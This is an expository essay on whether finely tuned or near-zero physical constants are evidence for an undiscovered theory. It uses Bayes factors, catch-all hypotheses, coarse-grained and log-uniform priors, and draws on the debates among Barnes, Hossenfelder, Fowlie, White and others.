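# Does a finely tuned or near-zero constant point to an undiscovered theory?

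## How a measured number can count as evidence for a theory nobody has

In a fine-tuning argument, physicists infer from the value of a measured number that the theory containing it is incomplete. The number looks arranged, the theory doesn't explain why, and they conclude that an undiscovered, better theory probably would. They have argued this way about the energy of empty space, which is far smaller than the known contributions to it, and about an angle in the theory of the strong nuclear force that is zero as far as anyone can measure. Particle physicists usually discuss this under the name "naturalness". *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) recounts how the search for natural theories dominated model building from the 1980s on. The particles that many of those models predicted have not appeared at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, and physicists now disagree about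 whether the reasoning was ever sound.

Evidence normally supports a theory that somebody has stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the eclipse of 1919 as an example. Einstein had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers saw the bending. Because the result was surprising, it should have greatly raised their credence in the theory (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1). Nobody has derived predictions from an unstated theory, so it isn't obvious that a measurement can support one, let alone how strongly.

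### Free parameters, and what "close to zero" means

A physical theory consists of equations and, usually, some numbers that the equations leave open, called free parameters. Newton's law of gravity, for example, fixes how the pull between two bodies weakens with distance, but the overall strength of the pull has to be measured. The astrophysicist Luke Barnes, in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), cites a count of 26 free parameters in the standard model of particle physics, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, and five more in the standard model of cosmology.

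Whether such a number is small depends on what one compares it with. The electron's mass is about $9 \times 10^{-31}$ in kilograms but about 511,000 in electronvolts, the unit that particle physicists prefer. Its ratio to the proton's mass is about 1/1836 in any units. Only a pure number like this ratio, called a dimensionless parameter, can be meaningfully close to zero.

In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll goes through eight supposed fine-tunings. He explains that physicists usually judge the size of a mass by comparing it with the Planck mass, about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ kilograms, which is calculated from the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. Near that mass the present theories of particles and of gravity stop working together, so it marks the top of the range they can describe. Angles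 are compared with a full circle. Carroll does not worry about the strength of electromagnetism, a pure number of about 1/137, because a few stray factors of π could account for it. His rough threshold for worry is $10^{-10}$.

Even a number far below that threshold may be no puzzle. The proton's mass is about $10^{-19}$ of the Planck mass, and physicists know why. The strong force, which holds the proton together, grows stronger as energy falls, but very slowly. If it has an unremarkable strength near the Planck energy, the energy must fall by many powers of ten before the force is strong enough to bind anything. The proton's mass roughly corresponds to that lower energy, so the known theory leads us to expect a tiny ratio. A small value is a puzzle only if the known theory makes it improbable, and stating that condition takes some probability theory.

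### What a measurement does to the odds

Take two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and a measured result $D$. Before taking the result into account, a physicist has some credence in each theory; these are the prior probabilities, or priors. Each theory also makes the result more or less probable, and the probability that a theory gives to the result is its likelihood. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

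The new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. That ratio, called the Bayes factor, measures how far the result should shift belief from one theory towards the other. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If a theory has a free parameter, the probability it gives to a result depends on the parameter's value. To get a single likelihood, we average over all the values, weighting each by how plausible it was before the measurement. In the simplest case, every value in a range of width $R$ is equally plausible and only a narrow window of width $\Delta$ fits the data, so the likelihood is $\Delta/R$. Barnes thinks that when physicists call a theory fine-tuned, they mean that it matches the observation in only a small part of the range it allows, which makes its likelihood tiny.

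Barnes gives an example with simple arithmetic. One theory, the "open theory", lets a parameter lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with no value favoured. Its rival, the "fixed theory", contains a symmetry that forces the parameter to be exactly 0.5. Suppose an experiment shows that the parameter lies within 0.001 of 0.5 and, for simplicity, that every value in that window fits the data perfectly and no other value fits at all. The probability of this result is 1 under the fixed theory and 0.002, the width of the window, under the open theory. The Bayes factor is 1/0.002, or 500 to 1 in favour of the fixed theory. A physicist who began with prior odds of 100 to 1 against the fixed theory should now hold odds of 5 to 1 in its favour. If these are the only two possible theories, the physicist's credence in the fixed theory should rise from about 1% to about 83%.

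The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the experiment's precision. Barnes imagines two measurements. The early, crude one, 0.45 ± 0.2, favors the fixed theory over the open one by only 2.5 to 1, while the better one, 0.50002 ± 0.00005, favors it by 10,000 to 1. The fixed theory gains so much because the better experiment could have ruled it out. A result of 0.51 would have done so, while barely affecting the case for the open theory.

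It may look as if a defender of the open theory could cheat, by adding the sentence "and the parameter is 0.5, give or take 0.001". The amended theory has a perfect likelihood. But before the measurement nobody had a reason to pick that window over the 499 others like it, so the amended theory deserves only one five-hundredth of the open theory's prior. It loses in the prior exactly what it gains in the likelihood. The fixed theory escapes this penalty because its symmetry is a reason for 0.5 that does not depend on having seen the answer. (It has to be a real reason. A symmetry that somebody picked out after the fact, from a large stock of possible symmetries, would deserve a penalty too.)

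Barnes adds an important qualification for unexplained constants. If every viable theory leaves the parameter open, measuring it to more decimal places lowers all their likelihoods together without changing their relative odds.

Real Bayes factors can be modest, even for one of the most famous successes in physics. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, slightly faster than Newton's theory can account for, and Einstein's general relativity gives the right rate with nothing to adjust. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) cites a calculation by William Jefferys and James Berger of a Bayes factor of about 30 to 1 for Einstein over Newton, well below the 500 to 1 in the toy example.

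Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. The philosopher Clark Glymour saw a problem in cases like this. If a fact is already certain, it has probability 1 whichever theory is true, so it seems unable to favour any of them. This problem would defeat fine-tuning arguments, since physicists measure the odd-looking number first and look for a theory afterwards. Barnes answers that a likelihood concerns what the theory would lead us to expect if we left the result itself out of what we take as given, so it doesn't matter whether anyone already knows the result. This seems right, though it requires people to judge what they would have expected had they not known the answer, which they are not very good at.

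### The planets that stay near the Sun

In *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021), Barnes illustrates the pattern with Ptolemy's model of the planets. Seen from the Earth, Mercury is never more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47. The model puts the Earth at the centre, and each planet moves on a small circle whose own centre travels around the Earth. Nothing in the model ties a planet to the Sun, so to match these observations, the centres of Mercury's and Venus's small circles have to be specially set to stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun.

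The Earth-centred model works with that setting, but a Sun-centred model doesn't need it. Mercury and Venus circle the Sun on smaller orbits than the Earth's, so we view their orbits from outside and always see the two planets within a limited angle of the Sun. The existence of a limit follows from the layout, but its size, 28 degrees for Mercury and 47 for Venus, depends on the sizes of the orbits, which the model leaves open.

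If each planet were equally likely to be anywhere around the sky relative to the Sun, Mercury would be within 28 degrees of the Sun about 16% of the time, and Venus within 47 degrees about 26% of the time. Both would be within those limits about 4% of the time, so seeing them there once would favour a model that imposes the limits by roughly 25 to 1. Years of such observations would raise that ratio much further, because planets free to move anywhere would have had many chances to exceed the limits.

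Barnes points out that astronomers did not move the Sun to the centre because of this argument. The example also benefits from hindsight, because we already have the better theory for comparison. An astronomer who knew only the Earth-centred model might notice the special setting and find it suspicious, but she would have no rival theory to put into Bayes' rule. Physicists are in the same position with the energy of empty space.

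### Putting credence on a theory nobody has formulated

A physicist can reserve some credence for the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has yet formulated. Philosophers call this hypothesis the catch-all. Ordinary Bayesian calculations leave it out, which amounts to assuming that the truth is among the theories already proposed. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, drop that assumption and include a catch-all in the calculation. When someone proposes a new theory, it receives part of the catch-all's credence, and the rest stays with the catch-all to cover theories not yet formulated.

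With the unlisted theory available, the argument from a strange number has three steps:

1. The known theory makes the measured value improbable.
2. Some unlisted theory might make the value probable.
3. So credence should move from the known theory towards the unlisted theory.

The unlisted theory has no equations, so nobody can calculate its likelihood directly. One can still estimate it roughly by asking how much of the credence in the unlisted theory belongs to theories that would force the observed value. Suppose the known theory gives the value a probability of 1 in 500. Suppose also that one fiftieth of the credence in the unlisted theory belongs to theories that force the value, and that the rest give it the same 1 in 500 probability. The likelihood of the unlisted theory is then about 0.022, and the Bayes factor in its favour is about 11. Prior odds of 1 to 10 in favour of an unlisted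 theory would rise to slightly better than even. The gain goes to the theories that force the value, whose share of the credence in the unlisted theory rises from one fiftieth to about nine tenths.

That factor of 11 is far below the 500 of the earlier example because here nobody has the theory. If none of the unlisted theories would make the value any more probable than the known theory does, the factor is exactly 1 and the credences don't change, however improbable the value was. But a value with a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$ under the known theory would give a factor of about $10^{14}$ even if only a millionth of the reserved credence went to theories that force that value. This is why physicists get more excited about extremely small numbers than about moderately small ones, and why so much depends on whether the estimate of 1 in $10^{20}$ is right.

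Much of the criticism targets step one, the claim that the value is improbable under the known theory. Fowlie replies to two physicists who hold that such a claim is meaningless. Sabine Hossenfelder objects that a probability distribution over values nobody has observed is useless extra structure, which Occam's razor should remove. James Wells argues that calling the constants improbable is a fallacy unless some random process selected them. Fowlie answers that the probabilities describe a person's uncertainty, not how the universe got its constants. He gives the example of a computer program that may be printing the 10,000th binary digit of pi. The digit isn't random, but anyone who hasn't worked it out is uncertain whether it is a 0 or a 1, and can sensibly give odds.

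Fowlie has the better of this exchange, I think most statisticians would agree, but winning it does not settle step one.

The harder question is which distribution a person in that state of uncertainty should use. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that the Bayesian defence of naturalness works only once somebody has chosen a prior over the possible values, and that this choice has no justification.

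Another objection is that any value is improbable if described exactly enough, just as any particular sequence of coin tosses is. This objection is compatible with step one, but implies that step one supports no conclusion without step two.

Step two, the claim that an unlisted theory might make the value probable, involves guessing about unknown theories. Carroll recalls that before 1998 many physicists, himself included, found it easier to imagine an unknown theory that made the energy of empty space exactly zero than one that made it tiny, so they expected zero. The expansion of the universe then turned out to be accelerating, which suggests that the energy is tiny but not zero. How much to trust such guesses depends partly on how often theorists succeed. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, model this by treating physicists as optimists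 or pessimists about theory building. They require the priors that physicists give to new theories to reflect their field's record of successful predictions.

Even if step three, the shift in credence, holds, the unlisted theory can remain improbable if its prior was low enough. Hossenfelder argues along these lines that a natural theory carries an additional assumption, such as a new symmetry, and that the Bayesian calculations omit the penalty for it. Fowlie grants that someone's prior odds could be lopsided enough to cancel the Bayes factor. The measurement would still change that person's odds by the full factor.

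### Tuning for life is a different question

"Fine-tuning" also has a better-known use. Many physicists hold that fairly small changes to certain constants would have left a universe without stars, chemistry or life, and some people infer that there is a designer, or a vast collection of universes with differing constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* rightly treats this separately from naturalness, because the two arguments apply Bayes' rule to different evidence. The argument about life uses the fact that life exists, while the argument about a missing theory uses the value of the constant, whether or not anything depends on it.

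Two of Carroll's examples show that whether a constant is unusually small and whether life depends on it are separate questions. The angle in the theory of the strong force is smaller than about $10^{-10}$, but life could exist just as well if it were larger. The neutron is about 1.0014 times as heavy as the proton, which is not an unusual ratio. Yet if the neutron were twice as heavy as the proton, hydrogen would be the only element, and if it were a little lighter than the proton, protons would decay and there would be no atoms.

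The energy of empty space comes up in both discussions, because a much larger value would have kept galaxies from forming. Its small value could therefore be explained by a selection effect, a bias in what can be observed that arises because observers need certain conditions to exist, without any theory that forces the value to be small. No such effect can explain the strong-force angle, because observers would exist whatever its value.

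## Why any value can be called surprising, and what answers that

The Higgs boson, a particle tied to the field that gives other elementary particles their mass, is at least fifteen powers of ten lighter than the Planck mass. Many particle physicists find this suspicious, because two large contributions to the mass would have to cancel over about fifteen digits to leave one so small. Hossenfelder (2017), in *To understand the foundations of physics, study numerology*, asks them to imagine that the mass were 1.1370982612166126 times the Planck mass instead. That number would not be fine-tuned by the usual standard, but a theory that doesn't predict the mass would need it set to sixteen decimal places to match, so there would be just as many digits to explain.

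Hossenfelder makes the same point about the curvature of space, which is zero within the accuracy of present measurements. If astronomers could measure it to sixty decimal places, they would have sixty digits to explain, whether or not all of them were zeros. And if a parameter can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of each exact value is zero, so no exact value is less probable than another. She concludes that physicists who call a value a coincidence must supply a probability distribution, and that they don't have one.

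In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who observed of the history of life that something has to happen, and that any particular outcome will look absurdly unlikely afterwards. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen called this sort of argument "annoyingly obtuse" and answered it with a story. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576 straws of different lengths, and you will die instantly unless you draw the shortest. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that somebody rigged the draw, even though you had to draw some straw and the 256,057th-shortest had exactly the same probability.

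Most people will agree with him about the straws, but the story doesn't explain what is wrong with the objection. Twenty coin tosses can also fall in 1,048,576 ways, and with coins a short calculation explains the error.

### Twenty heads and one irregular run

A fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. It has the same chance of producing the sequence HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHTH, but only the twenty heads would make anyone inspect the coin.

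Suppose that before the tosses our credence that the coin has two heads is 1 in 10,000. A two-headed coin is certain to give twenty heads, so the Bayes factor in its favour is 1,048,576. The odds go from 9,999 to 1 against to about 105 to 1 in favour, or a credence of about 99 percent.

The irregular run rules out a two-headed coin, but somebody could have fitted the coin with a hidden device that forces exactly this run. That hypothesis also makes the result certain, so it too gets a Bayes factor of 1,048,576, but its prior is very low. Suppose our credence before the tosses that the coin contains some such device is 1 in 10,000. There is a possible device for each of the 1,048,576 runs, and we have no reason to expect this run over the others, so the device for this run starts with a credence of about 1 in 10 billion. The Bayes factor raises that to about 1 in 10,000. The tosses rule out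 every other device, so our credence that the coin contains a device of some kind is still 1 in 10,000.

*Design and life* (2025), a course handout on the philosopher Roger White's work, explains how he makes this point with a lottery. A player's win is slight evidence that somebody rigged the lottery for that player, but it is not evidence for the broader claim that somebody rigged the lottery.

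A strictly alternating run (HTHTHT...) falls between these cases. Most of us have never heard of a coin that alternates, but it is easier to imagine than a coin that follows one particular irregular run, so we might give it a credence of one in a million beforehand. Twenty alternating tosses would then raise that credence to about a half.

So an improbable result is evidence against chance only if some rival hypothesis makes it more probable, and that hypothesis can't be one built to fit the result.

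Hossenfelder's imaginary Higgs mass is like the irregular run. Nobody knows a reason why a mass should be 1.1370982612166126 Planck masses, and a theory devised to yield that number would have to share its prior probability with theories for every other number of the same length. Physicists do know reasons why a parameter might be zero or very small. A symmetry can force it to be, and does in some known theories. A tiny value is therefore more like the run of heads, though how much more depends on how plausible such a symmetry is.

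In the comments under Hossenfelder's post, a reader asked whether she would suspect a reason if a constant of nature agreed with the square root of two to a hundred digits. She said she wouldn't, because she could see no objective ground for it. This is hard to accept, because if the known theory's probability is spread evenly over a range of ordinary size, such a match has a probability of about $10^{-100}$. The square root of two is common in geometry, and someone who sees only a one-in-a-billion chance that an unlisted theory would force the constant to take that value should still multiply the odds of an unlisted theory by about $10^{91}$.

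The same reader suggested a way to make "special" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. There are few short programs, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of binary digits can have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. Random digits would therefore be unlikely to have a very short program. This explains why the square root of two stands out and 1.1370982612166126 (as far as anyone knows) does not. But a constant that is unlikely under chance is evidence for a missing theory only if one also believes that deeper theories tend to yield numbers with short programs.

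None of this answers Hossenfelder's demand for a probability distribution. We know the probabilities for a fair coin but not for the Higgs mass, so the comparison with coins cannot tell us how probable any value of the mass is.

### What philosophers have meant by "surprising"

In 1948 the American mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished rare events from surprising ones. Every hand of thirteen cards in bridge is rare, with a probability of about 1 in 635 billion, but players pick up such hands all evening without surprise. Weaver proposed that an event is surprising if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other things that could have happened. His index of surprise takes the probability that the outcome would have on average and divides it by the probability $p$ of the outcome that occurred:

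$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{p}$$

All bridge hands are equally probable, so each has an index of 1, which is no surprise at all.

By the same formula, twenty heads also has an index of 1, since every run of twenty tosses is equally probable. For twenty heads to count as surprising, we have to group the runs by number of heads. The index is then about 131,000 for twenty heads and about 0.7 for ten. But the alternating run contains ten heads, so this grouping makes it look ordinary. Weaver's index measures surprise only after someone has chosen how to group the outcomes, and it provides no method for choosing.

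Paul Horwich's account, from 1982, brings in a rival hypothesis. As Bostrom sets it out, a fact is surprising if it meets four conditions:

1. Our beliefs about the circumstances made the fact very improbable.
2. Learning the fact makes those beliefs much less credible.
3. Some alternative view of the circumstances makes the fact highly probable.
4. That alternative had a small prior, but not too small.

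Twenty heads passes the test. The run is improbable if the coin is fair but certain if the coin is two-headed, which had a prior of 1 in 10,000. Seeing it therefore lowers our credence that the coin is fair from 99.99 percent to about 1 percent. The irregular run fails because the only alternative that makes it probable had a prior of 1 in 10 billion.

George Schlesinger objected that some facts surprise us even though we see no alternative explanation. For example, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each, and all three belong to the same man, who owned no others. Everyone would be astonished, but hardly anyone would conclude that the tornado was drawn to his houses. This seems to be a fact about human psychology, since people can be astonished by something that should barely change their beliefs.

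Bostrom recommends giving up the notion of surprise in these arguments. To show that a fact meets Horwich's conditions, one has to say how probable it is under each hypothesis and what the priors are, and those numbers can go straight into Bayes' rule. Someone who calls the fact surprising without being able to supply them, then infers a rival explanation from the surprise, is arguing in a circle.

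White reaches a similar position in *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007). He describes three beaches. The pebbles are scattered on one, get smaller towards the water on another, and form a smiling stick figure on the third. We can suppose that all three arrangements are equally improbable if the pebbles fell by chance. The pebbles ordered by size count against chance because physical processes often link simple quantities such as size and position. The stick figure counts against it because a person arranging pebbles will probably make something recognisable. Neither reason favours one particular scatter. So a striking pattern counts against chance if a biased process would be more likely to produce it, and the fact that it is striking adds no further evidence.

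White then applies this test to the origin of life. Suppose that life was very unlikely to arise by chance and, as most researchers assume, that nobody arranged it. White argues that blind physical laws have no tendency to produce things that people find marvellous, so the improbability of life gives these researchers no reason to doubt that it was a lucky accident. The test gives a different result for a constant near zero, because symmetries produce zeros, much as waves sort pebbles, whereas the laws of nature have no known tendency to produce life.

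Knab, in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake* (2016), replies that a blind process can leave evidence of bias even if nobody can say in advance which way it would lean. He imagines a coin-shaped object that formed naturally in a crack in the Earth's crust. It could be weighted in any way, towards heads or towards tails, and every weighting $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It lands heads once with probability ½, the same as a fair coin. But its probability of landing heads twice is

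$$\int_0^1 w^2 \, dw = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

whereas for a fair coin it is ¼. Two heads are therefore mild evidence for the natural coin, although it was no likelier to favour heads than tails.

He gets a larger effect from a typewriter with 26 keys, where the alternative to pure chance is an unknown bias towards some keys. The string "alkklaaal" favours the bias hypothesis by about 80 to 1, because it repeats letters. The string "alkwersbn", which has no repeats, favours chance by a factor of between 3 and 4. Knab thinks molecules such as DNA, which repeat the same few components, resemble the first string.

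Repetition does not help much with a single constant, as Knab recognises when he turns to the universe as a whole. He uses a natural die with a quintillion ($10^{18}$) sides. It is either fair or loaded to always land on one particular number, and each possibility gets the same prior. Someone rolls it once and gets 42. Knab says we should now think the die is a quintillion times more likely to be loaded for 42 than to be fair.

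His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't make the roll evidence of loading. With those priors, the probability that the die was fair was about one in a quintillion before the roll, and it is exactly the same afterwards. We were already almost certain that the die was loaded, and the roll only showed us which number it was loaded for. This is the same problem as with the irregular run, but with different priors. Anyone who shares Knab's priors has a reason to look for explanations of constants in general, but that reason is no stronger for an odd-looking constant than for an ordinary one.

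Dan Baras (2019) argues that we lack sufficient reason to accept what he calls the striking principle, which holds that certain facts, such as a long run of alternating heads and tails, give us reason to believe that they are not due to chance. In *Calling for Explanation* (2022), he concludes that "calling for explanation" is a figure of speech with no fixed meaning. He thinks we are right to be suspicious of the alternating run, but only because we know from experience that natural constraints often produce simple patterns and that people who tamper with things tend to produce results that mean something to people.

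Bhogal (2024), in *Calling for Explanation*, a review of the book, isn't convinced. All the simple patterns of coin tosses he has seen were due to chance, so it is not obvious that his own experience supports the suspicion. He also suspects circular reasoning, because scientists may have favoured theories that explained the striking facts, and the success of those theories would then partly reflect the scientists' own taste. His example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of 2.725 degrees above absolute zero in almost every direction. In the Big Bang theory of the 1970s, parts of the sky that had never been in contact could match only if the universe had started in just the right state. This uniformity disturbed cosmologists, but a random-looking pattern would not have, even though it would have needed an equally exact starting state.

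In an earlier paper on coincidence, Bhogal connects this to what he calls the grain, or level of detail, of an explanation. A coincidence has an explanation, but one far more detailed than the fact we wanted to understand. A complete list of the temperature at every point in the early universe would entail that the sky is uniform, but someone who asked why it is uniform would feel that the list didn't answer the question.

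Baras is more convincing about what makes something evidence, since in these examples strikingness need only point towards likely rival explanations. But Bhogal's worry about circular track records is serious. The best way to avoid the circularity is to look at cases where a later experiment could find the suspected mechanism or fail to find it, regardless of what anyone had found striking.

### Sorting values into kinds

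Weaver's index lacked a rule for grouping outcomes. The coin example suggests one, which is to put two values in the same kind unless some theory under consideration gives a reason to expect one more than the other. Sorting exact values into broad kinds is called coarse-graining, and a coarse-grained prior assigns probabilities to the kinds.

Suppose the measured value $x$ belongs to kind $K$. The Bayes factor for theory $T_2$ over theory $T_1$ then splits into two parts:

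$$\frac{P(x \mid T_2)}{P(x \mid T_1)} = \frac{P(K \mid T_2)}{P(K \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(x \mid K, T_2)}{P(x \mid K, T_1)}$$

The first part compares how probable each theory makes a value of that kind. The second compares how each theory spreads that probability among the values of that kind. If both spread it in the same way, the second part equals 1 and has no effect. Hossenfelder's sixteen digits belong to the second part, and they are hugely improbable under both theories, to the same degree.

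In an example with invented numbers, a parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the known theory makes every value in that range equally likely. We think an unlisted theory might have a mechanism that forces the value close to zero or close to a simple fraction, and we give each possibility a probability of 5 percent.

| Kind of value | Probability under the known theory | Probability under the unlisted theory | Bayes factor for the unlisted theory |
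|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.001 of zero | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Within 0.001 of ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or ¾ | 0.010 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Anything else | 0.989 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The last row shows that an ordinary value counts slightly against the unlisted theory, because that theory had put some of its probability on the special values. If we multiply each Bayes factor by the probability that the known theory gives to that kind of value, and add up the results, we get 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.90 = 1. The sum is 1 for any choice of kinds and any pair of theories, as long as the known theory gives every kind some probability. So if some values raise our credence in a missing theory, others have to lower it, and a physicist who would have counted every possible value as evidence for one has made an arithmetic mistake.

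We could split "anything else" further, say into values with an even third decimal and values with an odd one. None of the theories we are considering makes either more likely, so both halves would have a Bayes factor of 0.91 and the split would not change how the theories compare.

Theories in physics give reasons to distinguish some kinds of value. A symmetry can make a parameter vanish, make two parameters equal, or fix their ratio to one of small whole numbers. Some mechanisms might also drive a parameter to the boundary between two kinds of behaviour, such as the temperature at which a substance is about to melt. Particle physicists commonly sort values more crudely. Hossenfelder's *Screams for Explanation* (2018) describes the general use of "natural" for theories whose dimensionless parameters are not far from 1. That sorting puts 0.5 and 0.5137 in the same kind, so it would discard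 all the evidence in Barnes's example, where a symmetry forces a parameter to be exactly 0.5.

The rival explanations also determine where one kind of value ends and the next begins. If a symmetry would hold a parameter at zero except for corrections of up to a thousandth, then "near zero" should mean within a thousandth of zero. Sometimes "near zero" has to be split into "exactly zero" and "tiny but not zero". Physicists who before 1998 expected the energy of empty space to be exactly zero were right to treat these as different kinds, even though the energy turned out to be tiny but not zero.

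The 5 percent figures still need a basis in what physicists know about how parameters get their values, and people can reasonably disagree about what that basis is.

### Kinds chosen after the number is known

In practice, nobody draws up such a table beforehand. Physicists name the kind only after measuring the number and noticing something about it.

Suppose the parameter comes out at 0.618. Somebody notices that this is close to the golden ratio minus one (0.61803...) and adds a new kind to the table, "within 0.001 of the golden ratio minus one", with 5 percent of the unlisted theory's probability. Under the known theory, that window has a probability of 0.002. The Bayes factor is therefore 25, and the unlisted theory seems to have good support.

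But the 5 percent was really for "some famous mathematical constant", and the golden ratio got all of it only because it matched. Before the measurement, the reciprocals of π and e, the natural logarithm of 2 and a good many others had equal claims. If there are 25 such candidates, each should get 0.2 percent. That is exactly what the known theory gives the window, and the Bayes factor drops from 25 to 1. This is the hidden device for the irregular run once more, with 25 candidates in place of a million. (If people may also combine several constants into a formula, the number of candidates grows very quickly.)

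One way to avoid this mistake would be to forbid new kinds once the number is known. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) describes a demanding version of that policy, the statistician I. J. Good's method of "imaginary results". A person thinks through every result an experiment could give and settles in advance on a prior they could accept in every case. Good knew that this could take a very long time. He allowed that a person might change a prior after seeing the actual result, under what he called rationality of type II, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

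The blog post *Good if make prior after data instead of before* argues that in real problems, refusing to change the prior after seeing the data often ends badly, because there are more possibilities than anyone listed at the start. In textbook problems, though, changing the prior this way amounts to counting the data twice. A commenter objected that in the post's main example, the prior probability of the thing in question doesn't change.

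The objection suggests a rule for doing this honestly. When somebody thinks of a new kind late, its probability has to come out of "anything else", which already included it. The unlisted theory's probabilities still add up to 1, and its prior against the known theory doesn't change. But we now see a previously overlooked reason for the unlisted theory to put more of its probability in one place than in another. That is a legitimate discovery, provided the reason would have been equally good if the number had come out differently.

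Someone who has never thought about how waves move pebbles can walk onto White's second beach, see the stones in order of size, and work out that moving water might sort them. She thought of this kind of explanation only after seeing the stones, but she hasn't tailored it to this beach, because water moves large stones differently from small ones on any beach. It is harder for her to say how probable she would have found that pattern beforehand. She could ask a friend who knows about waves, and hasn't been to the beach, to list the patterns he would expect. If sorting by size comes near the top of a short list, she can give it a large share of the probability. If it's the fortieth item, after a lot of prompting, she should give it very little.

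## Where a prior over possible values comes from

The calculations so far have used a uniform prior, which treats every value of the parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely under the known theory. To someone who knows nothing about the parameter, another prior can seem just as neutral, and it can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a parameter must lie somewhere between $10^{-40}$ and 1, and an experiment shows that it is below $10^{-10}$. Suppose also that an unlisted theory would give this result a probability of one half. With a uniform prior, the known theory gives it a probability of about $10^{-10}$, so the Bayes factor in favour of the unlisted theory is about 5 billion. A log-uniform prior instead gives the same probability to each factor of ten. Of the 40 factors of ten between $10^{-40}$ and 1, 30 lie below $10^{-10}$, so the known theory gives the result a probability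 of 0.75, and the Bayes factor is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. A physicist who began with a credence of 10% in an unlisted theory would become almost certain of it with the uniform prior, but would drop to about 7% with the log-uniform one.

A physicist can also split her credence between the two priors, for example by giving 99% to the uniform prior and 1% to the log-uniform prior. The known theory then gives the result a probability of about 0.0075, nearly all of it from the log-uniform part, and the Bayes factor is about 67, compared with 5 billion under the uniform prior alone. To keep the factor in the billions, she could give the log-uniform prior a credence of only about one in ten billion.

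The log-uniform prior also has a weakness, because it depends on the lower limit. If that limit were $10^{-12}$, only 2 of the 12 factors of ten would lie below $10^{-10}$, and the Bayes factor would be 3. There are infinitely many factors of ten between 0 and 1, and no obvious place to set the limit.

 The limit of $10^{-40}$ was only an assumption made for the example, and real theories seldom supply one.

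### The charge of circularity

Physicists who call a small number unnatural usually assume something like the uniform prior, often without stating it. Hossenfelder, in *Screams for Explanation*, represents it as a bell curve centred on zero with a width of 1. Typical values under that curve are not far from 1, and a value of $10^{-14}$ is very improbable. But under a bell curve of width $10^{-14}$, a value of $10^{-14}$ would be typical. She concludes that the argument is circular, because physicists assume that numbers should be near 1 and then derive the same expectation.

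A particle physicist would probably answer that a width of $10^{-14}$ is itself fine-tuned. Hossenfelder anticipates this and replies that, to call one width more plausible than another, the physicist needs a probability distribution over widths, then a distribution over those distributions, and so on.

Suppose we take one step of this regress and, not knowing the right width for the bell curve, give equal probability to each factor of ten between $10^{-40}$ and 1. Averaging over all these bell curves gives a roughly log-uniform prior for the parameter. So someone who accepts Hossenfelder's objection, and is unsure about the scale of the parameter, has no reason to find a small value surprising. Hossenfelder agrees with that conclusion, but reaches it by rejecting such priors altogether.

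If a parameter can be any positive number, it has no uniform prior. The range contains infinitely many intervals of length 1, and a uniform prior would have to give each the same probability. These probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if each is above zero and zero if each is zero. A log-uniform prior has the same problem at both ends of the range, because there are infinitely many factors of ten above 1 and below it.

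Fowlie (2018), in *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem*, uses the cutoff, the energy above which physicists no longer trust a theory, to limit the upper end of the prior. If a deeper theory takes over at the cutoff, it could constrain the parameters of the theory below, so it is reasonable to give little probability to masses far above the cutoff or to dimensionless parameters far above 1. Someone who regards the present theory of particles as final can't use this argument, and Fowlie thinks they are left with a prior spread infinitely thin. The cutoff also doesn't provide a lower limit, which the log-uniform prior needs too.

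Even over a finite range, a uniform prior depends on which quantity one treats as the parameter. If $x$ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the probability that it is below $10^{-10}$ is $10^{-10}$. If $x^2$ has the uniform prior instead, that probability is $10^{-20}$, and if the tenth root of $x$ does, it is 0.1. A log-uniform prior avoids this ambiguity, because if $x$ is log-uniform, so is every power of $x$.

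### Ignorance or chance

Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, presents the small mass of the Higgs boson as a paradox with three premises. One is that some process selected the parameters of the underlying theory and could have selected others. Wells allows any such process, whether quantum fluctuations at the birth of the universe or the Norse god Wotan throwing dice. Without one, he argues, there is no paradox.

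Wells accepts the premise of naturalness, though he finds it hard to state scientifically, and he thinks the reasoning that follows from it is sound. He also thinks physicists can use naturalness without knowing the exact distribution, because a narrower range of values is less probable as long as the probability density doesn't vary wildly across the region of interest. This is true, but the condition excludes the problematic log-uniform prior, whose density is ten billion times higher at $10^{-10}$ than at 1.

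One of Wells's examples suggests that the premise about chance is unnecessary. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Wells points out that physicists did not accept the equality of these masses as a coincidence. They were right to look for an explanation, and nobody had to imagine a process that picked the two masses at random to see that one was needed.

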